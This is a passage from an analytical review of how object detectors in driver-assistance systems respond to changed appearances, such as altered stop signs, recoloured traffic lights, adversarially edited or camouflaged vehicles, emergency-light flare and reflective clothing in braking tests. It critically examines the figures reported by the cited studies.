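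| Colour | 86 | 94 | 88 | 89 | 31 |
| Pattern | 65 | 94 | 88 | 82 | 48 |
| All three | 4 | 3 | 47 | 18 | 2 |

Colour matters much less than shape. A new colour lowers the mean detection rate for stop signs by 8 points and a new shape lowers it by 26. For hydrants, a new colour makes almost no difference, while a new shape lowers the rate by 62 points.

The effect also depends on the image generator. Asking for a different shape halves the detection rate for stop signs from Stable Diffusion 2 but hardly affects the rate for those from DALL-E 2, perhaps because DALL-E 2 often drew an octagon anyway. The average of 47% for DeepFloyd IF's hydrants with all three features changed is doubtful. It includes a rate of 7% for DETR, which is impossible with 50 images because each one counts for 2%. If the 7 is a misprint for 70, the average would be 60%.

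With all four features changed, YOLOv5 reported a stop sign in 2% of the images, averaged over the three generators, compared with 21 to 34% for the other four detectors. This is partly because YOLOv5 reports fewer stop signs in general. It found 71% of the unaltered ones, while the others found 91 to 95%. YOLOv5 also depends more on colour. Its rate fell by 23 percentage points when the sign changed colour, while the others' rates fell by at most 7.

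### What people saw

Whether these detections are errors depends on the object. Hydrants come in several colours, so a detector that still reports a recoloured one is right. A blue stop sign is a harder case, because it is arguably sensible for a car to stop at a blue octagon with the word STOP on it. Sato and colleagues therefore asked 82 people in the United States whether they saw the object in each picture.

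The paper's main result is that detectors still find 88% of the stop signs with altered text, while 93% of people do not see a stop sign in them. But the 88% is based on all 50 pictures that DeepFloyd IF made from the prompt, while the 93% is based on only three, which the researchers chose from those that had fooled at least one detector.

A bigger problem is that only 65% of people said there was a stop sign in photographs of real stop signs, and only 56% said so for generated images of unaltered signs. The questionnaire was titled "AI Images' Realism Survey", so some participants may have judged whether the picture looked real rather than what it showed. The 93% figure therefore overstates how often the alterations stop people from recognizing a stop sign. The fall from 56% to 7% is better evidence, because both figures come from generated images and the same question.

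People and detectors also rely on different features. When only one feature of a stop sign was changed, new text reduced people's recognition the most and a new pattern the least. On images from the same generator, a new shape had by far the largest effect on the detectors, and new text had one of the smallest. People read the sign, but training does little to make a general-purpose detector read it, because the stop signs in its training photographs nearly always have the same word on them.

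### Hidden features or a missing class

Sato and colleagues think that the generator adds subtle patterns that neural networks associate with stop signs but that mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained two image classifiers, which label a whole picture instead of drawing boxes. The first was trained on ordinary cut-outs of COCO objects and the second on "robustified" versions, processed to remove as many of these patterns as possible. Both classifiers correctly labelled 93% of the unaltered generated stop signs. With all four features changed, the first still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs and the second 61%.

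The 17-point gap suggests that subtle patterns play a part, but the 61% needs another explanation. A likely one is that COCO has no class for any other road sign. A classifier limited to COCO's classes has no better label for a blue square sign than "stop sign". A detector can also report nothing, but its training never required it to tell a stop sign from another labelled sign. One control would be to generate the same pictures without the word "stop" in the prompt. If detectors reported stop signs just as often in a "blue square sign with hello on it", the result could be explained without subtle patterns.

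The generators and detectors may have shared training images, so the researchers also trained small generators and classifiers on the same or different halves of three simple datasets. Using the same half made little difference, which makes shared images a less likely cause, though handwritten digits and tiny photographs are very different from street scenes.

### Printed signs in front of a Tesla

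To test a production car, Sato and colleagues printed 11 of the generated signs on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The driver's display showed a stop sign for 8 of the 11 (73%). A commercial system presumably recognises other road signs, so the lack of a class for them is a weaker explanation here than for the COCO detectors.

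The 11 printed signs came from varied prompts, which Sato and colleagues list in their supplement. Two of the successful signs came from giving Google Duet the plain prompt "stop sign", although the researchers say the results don't look like stop signs. Another was a red pentagon with a ghost and the word "halloween". Eight prompts asked for a colour other than red, and five of those signs worked, including a pink diamond and a blue square. All eight also changed the shape, text or pattern, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

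The researchers had picked images that scored highly with detectors, YOLOv5 in particular, so the 73% doesn't apply to generated signs in general. The prints also worked less reliably at other distances, and the researchers don't consider them an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. The test recorded what appeared on the display, not whether the car would have braked.

The newest detector in the study is YOLOv8, from 2023. It reported altered stop signs more often than YOLOv5 did, especially in images from DALL-E 2, so it was not an improvement in this respect. The results don't show how detectors from 2025 or 2026 would respond.

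### Why a test needs both kinds of change

A detector that is too sensitive to appearance misses objects, while one that is not sensitive enough reports objects that aren't there, which can also be dangerous. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an incident in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and slowed down while travelling at motorway speed.

The flip rate catches only the first kind of error, because it counts every change in the output as a failure. A detector that reports a stop sign for every sign on a pole would have a perfect flip rate of 0%, because recolouring or relettering the sign would never change the output. To expose this problem, the tester must also alter stop signs so that they are no longer stop signs, and count how often the detector still reports one.

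Engineers can make the same mistake in training. If they recolour stop signs at random in the training images but keep the label, they teach the network that a blue sign is also a stop sign. Random recolouring is appropriate for cars, since pink and brown cars are still cars.

Sato and colleagues suggest a second check that reads the sign and rejects it if the word "stop" is missing. On DeepFloyd IF images with altered text, this caught 92% of the false signs and wrongly rejected 4% of the genuine ones. It could catch as few as about 40% when the prompt also changed another feature. A car that relied on this check could also miss real stop signs that are too far away or too dirty to read.

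### Traffic lights, where colour is the message

When a traffic light changes colour, the correct output is clear. Lu and colleagues write the two kinds of test as rules about a model *m*, an image *i* and a change *τ*. A change such as adding snow should not affect the output, so *m*(*τ*(*i*)) = *m*(*i*). If *τ* turns the red lights green, the output should change in the same way, so *m*(*τ*(*i*)) = *τ*(*m*(*i*)). A detector that ignores colour can satisfy the first rule but not the second.

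The tool TigAug turns every red traffic light in a photograph green and every green one red, and leaves yellow ones unchanged. It cuts out each light, fills the hole, shifts the hue and blends the light back in. It also turns the light upside down so that red is still at the top and green at the bottom. Otherwise the light's colour and position would conflict, and the right answer for the detector would be less clear.

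Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on two datasets of real traffic lights, LISA from California and one from Bosch, and applied twelve changes to the test images. Five of the changes alter the lights themselves, by rotating them, shrinking them, swapping their colours, moving them or adding more. These five lowered mAP by an average of 36.5% relative to the original score. Rotation lowered it most (63.9%) and shrinking least (17.1%). The text gives no separate figure for the colour swap, but if 36.5% is a plain mean of the five, then swapping colours, moving lights and adding lights must average about 34%.

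Some of that loss comes from the editing itself. For each of seven changes, including the colour swap, reviewers judged between 32 and 56% of the images unnatural, and the models' scores fell less once those images were removed. Moving a light to one side involves the same cutting, filling and blending without changing its colour, so it could serve as a rough control for the swap.

Detection accuracy also differs between traffic-light colours in ordinary photographs. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) examined an SSD detector on 8,334 test images from the Bosch dataset. At an IoU cut-off of 0.5, its average precision (AP) was 0.752 for green lights, 0.599 for red and 0.560 for yellow. The overall AP was 0.478, which is the mean of those three scores and a zero for lights that are switched off, so it is a poor measure of how well the detector handles working lights.

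The gap between red and green is worrying because a car must not miss a red light. Gou and colleagues found that very bright red lights were common in the test images but rare in the training images. They generated 940 extra bright red and yellow lights and trained the detector further, which raised AP for red to 0.643 and left green almost unchanged at 0.748. The shortage of bright red lights therefore explains some of the gap, but most of it remained. Another possible cause is that the detector sometimes confused the rear lights of cars with traffic lights. These false positives would lower AP for red even if the detector found every red light.

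Neither study reports how often a detector labels a red light as green, which is the number that matters most for safety. Suppose a colour swap turns 500 green lights red, and the detector misses 50 of them and reports another 10 as green. AP for red counts all 60 as missed red lights. A car programmed to be cautious might still slow down for the 50 missed lights if its map shows a traffic light there, but the 10 false greens would signal that it can drive on.

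## Searching for the appearance a detector handles worst, and retraining on it

Most tests of appearance measure how well a detector does on each item in a list, such as the eleven colours in BEV2EGO. A search instead changes one object's appearance step by step, in whatever direction makes the detector do worse. The two methods measure different things. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which depends on whether any change makes a model fail, from probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model stays correct under random changes. The benchmark deals with changes too small for people to notice, but the distinction also applies to paint. A detector may find cars in almost every colour on the road and still miss one whose paint an algorithm has chosen to prevent detection.

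### A search limited to plausible appearances

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020), in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, built such a search for object detectors and tried it on YOLOv3. It relies on a synthesiser, a network that redraws an object with the look of another object of the same class. A shape encoder outputs a map that assigns each pixel to one part of the object. The map records where the parts are, so it carries the object's pose but almost nothing about its colour. An appearance encoder summarises the look of each part as a list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder draws the object from the map and the codes. Given a silver car's map and a red car's codes, the decoder should draw a red car in the silver car's pose.

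The synthesiser learned this from COCO objects without part labels. It was trained both to reconstruct an object from its own map and codes and to transfer the codes to a different object of the same class. The transfer has no correct picture to compare against, so a second network classified the result as real or fake. Earlier synthesisers described each part as a soft ellipse, which suits people but not buses or bicycles.

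To edit a photograph, the method removes the original object, fills the gap by inpainting and pastes the redrawn object in its place. The search then adjusts the codes to raise the detector's loss. An unrestricted search would often reach codes that the decoder turns into garbage, and the detector's failures on those images would not be evidence of how it handles cars.

Shetty and colleagues therefore restrict the search to mixtures of real appearances. They pick several objects of the same class as templates, and the new code for each part must be a weighted average of the templates' codes for that part:

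new code = *α*₁ × code of template 1 + … + *α*ₙ × code of template *n*

Each part has its own set of positive weights that add up to 1, so with three template cars and four parts, the search adjusts 12 weights. It might give a car the bonnet of a red template and doors halfway between a white template and a blue one. In each of ten steps, the method calculates how every weight affects the detector's loss and shifts the weights accordingly.

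Restricting the search to mixtures of real appearances keeps the pictures plausible, but a mixture can still be rare or non-existent on the road. The midpoint between a red car and a white one might be pink, and few cars have doors in a different colour from the bonnet.

### What the search did to YOLOv3

Shetty and colleagues created three edited test sets of about 37,000 COCO images each. They chose the objects at random but left out very small and very large ones. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 and the share of objects for which the detector's confidence fell.

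| Optimised change | mAP | Confidence fell, edited objects | Confidence fell, untouched objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | – | – |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 | 75% | 59% |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 | 78% | 59% |
| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 | 77% | 62% |

The abstract of the paper by Shetty and colleagues reports a drop of more than 20 points from changing the appearance of one object, but that figure includes changes of position and size. Changing appearance alone lowers mAP by 18.8 points. Editing two objects lowers it by 43%. The paper gives this drop as 57%, but that is the share of the original score that remains. Shetty and colleagues measured these drops only on COCO, so there are no matching figures for VOC or for BDD100K's driving images.

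For comparison, they also optimised pixel noise inside the box of a single object, within the usual limit of 8 per colour value. This reduced mAP to 58.7, about as low as changing one object's appearance and position did. Searching through visible, nameable changes can therefore reduce mAP as much as searching through invisible noise.

The starting score of 81.2 is unusually high because the images come from the detector's training set. The same detector scored 46.1 on COCO's test images. So the score may fall partly because the detector was not trained on the redrawn object, whatever its appearance.

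The table also has no control in which objects are redrawn with their original appearance. The synthesiser draws every object at 128 by 128 pixels and scales it to fit, which can blur large objects. In three printed examples, this kind of redrawing did not lower the detector's confidence (it went from 0.89 to 0.91 for a bird, stayed at 1.0 for a ball and rose from 0.82 to 0.93 for a dog), but three examples are too few to rule out an effect on average. A second useful control would be to choose the weights at random instead of optimising them. The fall in mAP with random weights would show the average effect of a new appearance, and any further fall with optimised weights would be due to the search.

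If redrawing an object raised or lowered the detector's confidence at random, confidence would fall for about half of the objects. It fell for 75% of the edited objects, well above half, but the 59% of untouched objects for which it fell is not far from what chance would produce.

Some of the failures suggest why the detector went wrong. It labelled a cow a "horse" after a change of colour, and a person a "dog" after a slight change of hue. It labelled a dog redrawn in white a "sheep" in a picture with real sheep nearby. In other pictures, the search gave a frisbee, a stop sign and a fire hydrant the colours of their backgrounds, and the detector reported nothing.

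### Whether people still recognise the object

An edit is a fair test only if the object still belongs to its class. Shetty and colleagues showed people 250 real and 250 edited objects, each marked with a box, and had three people judge whether each object belonged to the stated class. The majority accepted the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the edited ones. They accepted only 11% of the labels that the researchers had shuffled, so they were evidently paying attention.

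The 7% of edits that failed this check are probably too few to explain most of the fall in mAP. But the check is easier than the detector's task, because the box shows people where to look and the question names the class. Someone may recognise a camouflaged hydrant inside a box but not notice it in the street. For camouflaged objects, a fairer comparison would show people the whole image for a second or two and ask what is in it.

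The participants also rated how typical each object looked, from 1 to 5. Most real objects scored 4 or 5, while the edited ones tended to score between 2 and 3. On real objects, YOLOv3's accuracy was above 70% for those rated 5 but between 35 and 40% for those rated 1 to 3. This supports the idea that unusual looks cause misses in real images too, although some of the unusual real objects may have been partly hidden or in odd poses.

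### Vehicles edited to match their surroundings

More recent searches have had much larger effects. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used a diffusion model to make vehicles resemble their surroundings. The detectors they targeted had an AP50 of between 86 and 98 on the original images and between 11 and 28 on the edited ones. Two earlier methods left AP50 at about 60 or higher on the same images. (The "more than 38%" in the abstract is the margin over those methods, not the fall from the original images.)

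The edits also transferred to detectors that were not used in the search, lowering their AP50 by at least 47 points. By contrast, most of the errors that Boreiko and colleagues found with SCROD affected only some detectors. This is probably because a car that blends into its background is harder for any detector to distinguish, while a pink coupe still has clear edges, so whether a detector calls it a bus depends on what that detector has learned about pink.

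Matching a vehicle to its surroundings also leaves people with fewer visual cues, but the study has little evidence of how this affects them. Participants chose which method's result best matched the surroundings, which doesn't show whether they could still see the vehicle. Fang and colleagues also asked multimodal language models whether the images contained a vehicle, and the models' accuracy fell by at least 54 points. Some of the edited vehicles may therefore be hard for anyone to find, so missing them wouldn't be a weakness specific to detectors.

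The images also differ from ordinary driving scenes. One set consists of COCO photographs of vehicles, including boats and aircraft, and the other of aerial photographs from New Zealand. Some edits match a vehicle to its exact location, while others match it to something common in that type of scene, so that the result depends less on location. Fang and colleagues edited single photographs and acknowledge that they don't model the vehicle's geometry, its material or changes of viewpoint. The detector's confidence also fell when they projected edited images onto small printed models, but this doesn't show whether one fixed paint scheme would keep causing misses on a car in traffic, which the camera sees from changing angles.

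### What a worst case says about ordinary paint

Suppose detector A misses any given car in 0.1% of possible paint designs, and detector B misses it in 20%. With either detector, a perfect search would find a design for each car that makes the detector miss it.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with random designs | 0.1% | 20% |
| Miss rate after a perfect search | 100% | 100% |

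The search gives both detectors the same score, although B misses 200 times as many cars in randomly chosen paint. Even a tester who picks designs at random will find rare failures after enough tries. If each design causes a miss with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one miss in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For detector A, 3,000 tries give a 95% chance. An optimised search finds a miss much faster because it uses the detector's calculations to choose each step.

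*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) treats the average-case probability as a long-run frequency, the share of independently generated random changes that leave a model's output the same. To apply this to cars, a tester has to sample paint in the proportions found on the road, where more than half of all cars are white or black. A search doesn't sample paint in those proportions, so it can't provide the failure probability that a safety case may need. A fall of 18.8 points in mAP after a search doesn't show whether ordinary paint has a large effect or almost none.

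The worst case matters when someone chooses an appearance to avoid detection, because the frequency of ordinary paint is then irrelevant. It can also matter by accident, as when a delivery company makes a rare pattern common by painting it on 5,000 vans. If that pattern is one of the 0.1% that defeat detector A, the detector will keep missing the company's vans. Testing common liveries one by one would address this risk better than averaging over random colours.

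Like SEFAR, a search can suggest what to examine in a paired test, such as whether YOLOv3 associates certain colours with certain animals. A thorough search that finds no failure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that none exists, since a different search might find one.

### Two ways to improve after retraining

Engineers can add the edited images, with their original labels, to the training set and train the detector further. If its scores rise, it may have become more accurate in general, less sensitive to paint, or both. In the invented figures below, two retrained versions find the same share of brown cars.

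| Detector | Silver cars found | Brown cars found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 94.0% | 91.5% | 2.5 points |
| Retrained version A | 96.0% | 93.5% | 2.5 points |
| Retrained version B | 94.0% | 93.5% | 0.5 points |

Only version B responds less to the change of colour, but version A is the better detector in this example because it finds more silver cars and just as many brown ones. The gap can also shrink because a detector gets worse at finding silver cars. A tester therefore needs both scores, and readers of a study that reports only the accuracy on ordinary photographs can't tell whether the detector has become less sensitive to the edit.

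The retraining results of Shetty and colleagues are of this kind. They trained one copy of YOLOv3 further on a mixture of real and edited images, and compared it with another trained further on real images only. The table gives the mAP of their best version in each group, measured on unedited photographs.

| Training images | Test images | Real only | Real and edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 46.2 | 47.1 |
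| COCO | VOC | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| COCO | UnRel | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| VOC | VOC | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| VOC | UnRel | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| BDD100K | D2-City | 34.7 | 35.1 |

The gains are consistent but small. They are largest on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual situations, and smallest on the driving images (D2-City comes from dashboard cameras in China). The BDD100K version changed only the objects' appearance, while the best COCO and VOC versions also moved them.

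The gains on COCO may have little to do with the search. AutoAugment, a standard method that transforms whole images without attacking the detector, reached 47.0 on COCO, 67.6 on VOC and 40.4 on UnRel, almost the same as the best version trained on edited objects. Combining AutoAugment with edited objects gave the highest scores (47.8, 68.1 and 41.5), so each method adds something to the other.

Restricting the search to plausible appearances was important. When the search could move the codes freely, training on the results lowered all three scores below the original detector's. A similar problem appeared on BDD100K. It has only ten, fairly distinct classes, so making the detector confuse them took large, unrealistic changes, and training on the resulting images barely helped. Shetty and colleagues obtained the gains in the table by having the search reduce only the detector's confidence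 that an object was present.

Training against pixel noise involves a similar trade-off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary training produces accurate but brittle models, while training on worst cases produces robust but overcautious ones. As a compromise, it proposes requiring the model to be right under most changes rather than all of them. For car paint, this might mean accepting a few errors on bizarre designs to get better results on the colours people buy.

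The table does not show how the retrained YOLOv3 responds to a new search, but one experiment on COCO gives indirect evidence. Shetty and colleagues repeated the process there, attacking the newly trained detector each time, and the scores kept rising slowly over four rounds. The later searches were evidently still finding images the detector could learn from, so the first round is unlikely to have removed the weakness.

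### Larger gains from other kinds of edit

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveFlow*, report much larger improvements for 3D object detectors, which estimate each object's position and size. They edit the weather and surroundings in training photographs but preserve the objects. Adding snowy copies of the training images raised average precision for cars over 13 kinds of corruption from 26.4 to 39.8 for MonoGround, a detector that works from a single camera image. Using six kinds of edit raised it to 42.3.

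In this case, retraining with the snowy copies made the detector less sensitive to the change in conditions. AP rose from 14.2 to 41.2 in artificial fog but only from 46.2 to 47.2 in artificially brightened images, so the gap between them shrank from 32 points to 6. The edits left the cars themselves unchanged, so the result shows that retraining can reduce sensitivity to fog, but not whether it can do the same for paint. Colour jitter, which randomly shifts the colours of training images, left MonoGround's average at 26.4.

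The results also depend heavily on keeping the objects intact. When Lin and colleagues made the snowy copies with a ControlNet that didn't reliably preserve the cars, MonoGround's average fell to 10.3, and with six kinds of edit it fell to 1.1, because the detector was learning from labels that no longer matched the pictures. The gains were also smaller in real conditions. On real rain and darkness in nuScenes, snowy training images raised another detector's mAP from 25.9 to 27.9.

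*LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) does change the vehicles. Its system edits driving videos according to written instructions, and can replace a van with a yellow taxi that follows the same path. The researchers trained BEVFormer, another 3D detector, on 8,000 real frames from the Waymo dataset, and then on those frames plus 8,000 copies with the vehicles replaced. AP rose from 0.121 to 0.134 at an IoU of 0.3, from 0.053 to 0.064 at 0.5, and from 0.010 to 0.013 at 0.7.

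These relative gains of 11 to 21% start from very low scores, and the second training set is twice as large as the first. If the detector went through each set the same number of times, it also trained for twice as long on the second. Adding 8,000 more real frames instead might have helped more. Training with 8,000 frames that the system had rendered without replacing any vehicle would have isolated the effect of the new vehicles. The replacements differ in shape as well as colour, so they aren't pure appearance edits. He and colleagues also didn't test whether the retrained detector responds less to a change of vehicle.

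### When augmentation leaves the gap in place

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ColorSense*, measured how colour contrast between an object and its background relates to accuracy, though mostly for image classifiers rather than driving detectors. They labelled the main colour of the object and of the background in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A "hard" image has the same colour label for both, like a grey car on a grey road, and an "easy" one has strong contrast between them. All the classifiers did better on the easy images, typically by 2 to 3 percentage points. Models also located objects more accurately in easy images, with 73.1% accuracy at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 70.8% in hard ones.

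Longer training with stronger augmentation reduced the gap in classification accuracy by only 0.58 points on average. For land vehicles the results were mixed.

| Model family | Gap, standard training | Gap, advanced training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4.35 | 4.87 |
| ResNet | 6.59 | 4.27 |
| ResNeXt | 4.63 | 5.87 |

The gap for land vehicles shrank in one family and grew in the other two, so general augmentation can't be relied on to reduce sensitivity to colour. This doesn't show that training on recoloured cars would fail, because the augmentation methods weren't designed to vary an object's colour against its background.

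Chiu and colleagues also compared different photographs instead of edited pairs. A brown animal in brown undergrowth is often also partly hidden, which would make it harder to detect whatever its colour. When they converted the images to greyscale, the gap shrank but did not disappear, so colour explains only part of it.

To measure whether retraining has removed a detector's sensitivity to paint, testers need to run a paired test before and after retraining, on cars and streets that were not in the training set. They should create some of the pairs with a different editing tool, because the detector may only have learned to cope with the traces left by the first one. To find the retrained detector's worst case, they have to run the search again from scratch. The old images contain the appearances that defeated the old detector, and the retrained detector could do well on them but still have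 new weaknesses.

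## Tests with real objects: emergency lights, reflective clothing and paint

A tester can avoid the traces an editing tool leaves in an image by changing the object itself, for example by switching on a car's lights, dressing a dummy in another jacket or painting a board. The test needs no null edit, because the camera records a real change. However, every combination takes another recording or another run on a track, so most of these tests use a handful of cars and a few repetitions. Many also measure something other than an object detector's output, such as whether a car brakes or how much laser light a surface returns.

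### Flashing lights on a parked car

For *PaniCar*, researchers put red and blue emergency lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half of the video and flashing for the second. They then ran YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in the label "car" stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it rose and fell repeatedly, dropping below 0.4 for YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In two frames from another Tesla video, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

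Flashing lights change how a car looks without changing its position or outline, but they also cause flare, which is light scattered inside the camera's lens. Flare spreads beyond the car, so a test with flashing lights changes the whole image as well as the car's appearance.

To check that the lights caused the changes in confidence, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The confidence of all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second only when the lights were on. A light sensor pointed at the lights in a laboratory recorded the same frequency.

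At 1.3 cycles per second, each cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 21 metres. Object trackers, programs that keep track of objects from one frame to the next, might fill the gaps in detection, since the detector finds the parked car during part of each cycle. The researchers tried three trackers on the output of Faster R-CNN, but the losses remained.

The videos came from seven driver-assistance systems: the Tesla, a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and off-the-shelf units from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The four detectors run on these videos were publicly available models trained on COCO, so the results don't show what Tesla's own software detected, as the researchers acknowledge.

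The size of the effect varied widely. In recordings of a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. The researchers also tested 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red and blue set. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN found the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames.

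An appendix compares blue, yellow and red lights and concludes that colour makes no difference, because all three widened the range of confidence values. But a range doesn't show how often confidence is low, and the results for the blue set were very different from those for the red-and-blue set. The two sets were different products, so the difference could be due to colour, brightness or flash pattern.

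The comparison of vehicle colours is weaker still, because the researchers reported only how often detection confidence fluctuated, not how far it fell for each colour. The cars were a yellow Fiat Panda, a red Peugeot 207 and two Toyota RAV4s, one white and one silver, which would have made a good pair for measuring the effect of colour.

### Filtering out the flare

The researchers tried four existing software methods for removing flare on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, and none solved the problem. With the best one, Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 without any filter.

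The researchers' own remedy, Caracetamol, sends each frame through a network trained to remove the flare of emergency lights, and then to a retrained copy of the detector. The original detector also processes the unfiltered frame, so the system keeps every detection it would have made before. To retrain the copy, the researchers added artificial flashing lights to about 27,500 night-time photographs from BDD100K. The table shows the average confidence for cars in the YouTube videos, with the share of detections above 0.5 in brackets.

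| Detector | Original | Retrained only | Filter and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (51%) | 0.54 (89%) | 0.71 (100%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (71%) | 0.80 (91%) | 0.81 (95%) |
| SSD | 0.49 (47%) | 0.40 (27%) | 0.56 (56%) |

Nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from retraining, while YOLOv3 needed both steps to raise its average substantially. The average improvement of 0.20 in the paper's abstract covers only these two detectors, not SSD, which improved by 0.07.

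The benefit also depends on the confidence threshold. The share of YOLOv3's detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a car with a strict threshold would do worse. The researchers measured only the confidence for cars, not false positives, so a detector that had learned to report a car wherever lights flash would do well on this test.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

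The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, dressed an adult dummy in different outfits on a test track, which researchers using the CARLA simulator couldn't do with the same simulated pedestrian. It tested automatic emergency braking in three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Such braking depends on the car detecting the pedestrian and then deciding to brake.

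*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests in which each car approached a crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark while a dummy moved into its path from the near or the far side. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing under a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux; American federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning that they send light back towards its source, so a driver sees them shine in the headlamps.

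The average percentage reductions in speed with low beams come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An average below 100% means at least one run ended in a collision.

| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
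| CX-5, none | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 33 | 58 | 0 |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 |
| Forester, none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forester, 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Forester, 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in one of 53. Clothing had the clearest effect on the CX-5 at 20 lux, where the car slowed by an average of 84% for a dummy in black clothing but by zero when reflective strips were added. We can't learn much about the effect of clothing from the CR-V's results without lighting, because with its low beams on, the car didn't slow for the dummy in any outfit.

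No outfit was best for both of the cars that struggled. White clothing helped the CR-V whenever there was some light, but at 20 lux the CX-5 slowed far less for white than for black. The jacket helped the CX-5 at the two lower light levels and eliminated the CR-V's response at the two higher ones. In BEV2EGO's generated scenes, no colour was best or worst for every type of car either.

Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers because the moving pattern looks like a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have treated the strips as separate pieces because the black clothing between them is hard to see, but they don't know whether this is the cause. They also warn that testing with standard dummies may lead manufacturers to build systems that work only for a narrow range of appearances. The dummies in the institute's ordinary ratings wear black shirts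 and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned a rating of "advanced" in the night-time version.

The Forester probably slowed much less before its single collision than IIHS reports. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but 82% is the average for all runs with reflective strips at 10 lux. Testers stopped after two successful runs in a row, and the total of 53 runs fits 25 conditions with two runs each and one with three. The 82% would then be the average of five runs, four of them at 100%, so the car would have slowed by about 10% in the run that ended in a collision. That also fits the Forester's overall average of 98%.

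Each figure in the table averages at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. An average of 50% could mean that the car halved its speed in every run, or that it stopped in half the runs and hit the dummy at full speed in the rest. The result for reflective strips is less ambiguous, because neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed in any run.

### High-visibility workwear on newer cars

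Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric rather than on black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether this would prevent the problem. Later that year, the American motoring organisation AAA tested such clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Four cars each drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road, five times in each condition. The dummy wore its standard clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips that met the strictest American standard, ANSI Class 3. There was no street lighting at night. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided.

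| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Across all four cars, high-visibility clothing made almost no difference at night. The cars avoided 13 collisions in 20 runs with it, compared with 12 with standard clothing. However, the results for individual cars changed in opposite directions. The Accord did not warn or brake in any of its five runs with high-visibility clothing. The Malibu warned and braked in all five, compared with four runs with standard clothing.

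Five runs with each type of clothing is a small sample, however. The Accord braked in three of its ten night runs, all with standard clothing. If clothing had no effect, all three would fall in the standard group about one time in twelve. The CR-V, also a Honda, never slowed for reflective clothing, which makes a real effect more likely, but the two cars may use different software.

In the Tesla's daytime tests, the driver released the accelerator after a warning, which slowed the electric car. The automatic brakes never engaged for the dummy in standard clothing, so the three runs without a collision depended on the driver's response. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. With high-visibility clothing, the brakes engaged in every run, but the car still hit the dummy once.

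### How much laser light paint returns

Paint can affect a lidar as well as a camera, but in a different way. A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures how long the reflection takes to return. It registers a point only if the reflection is strong enough to stand out from the noise, so paint that reflects little of the laser light can cause the lidar to miss points on an object.

If a surface fills the beam, it receives the whole pulse, apart from what the air absorbs, however far away it is. A matt surface then scatters the reflected part in all directions, and the share that enters the sensor's lens falls with the square of the distance. The returned power *P* therefore depends on the reflectivity *ρ* and the distance *R*:

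*P* ∝ *ρ* / *R*²

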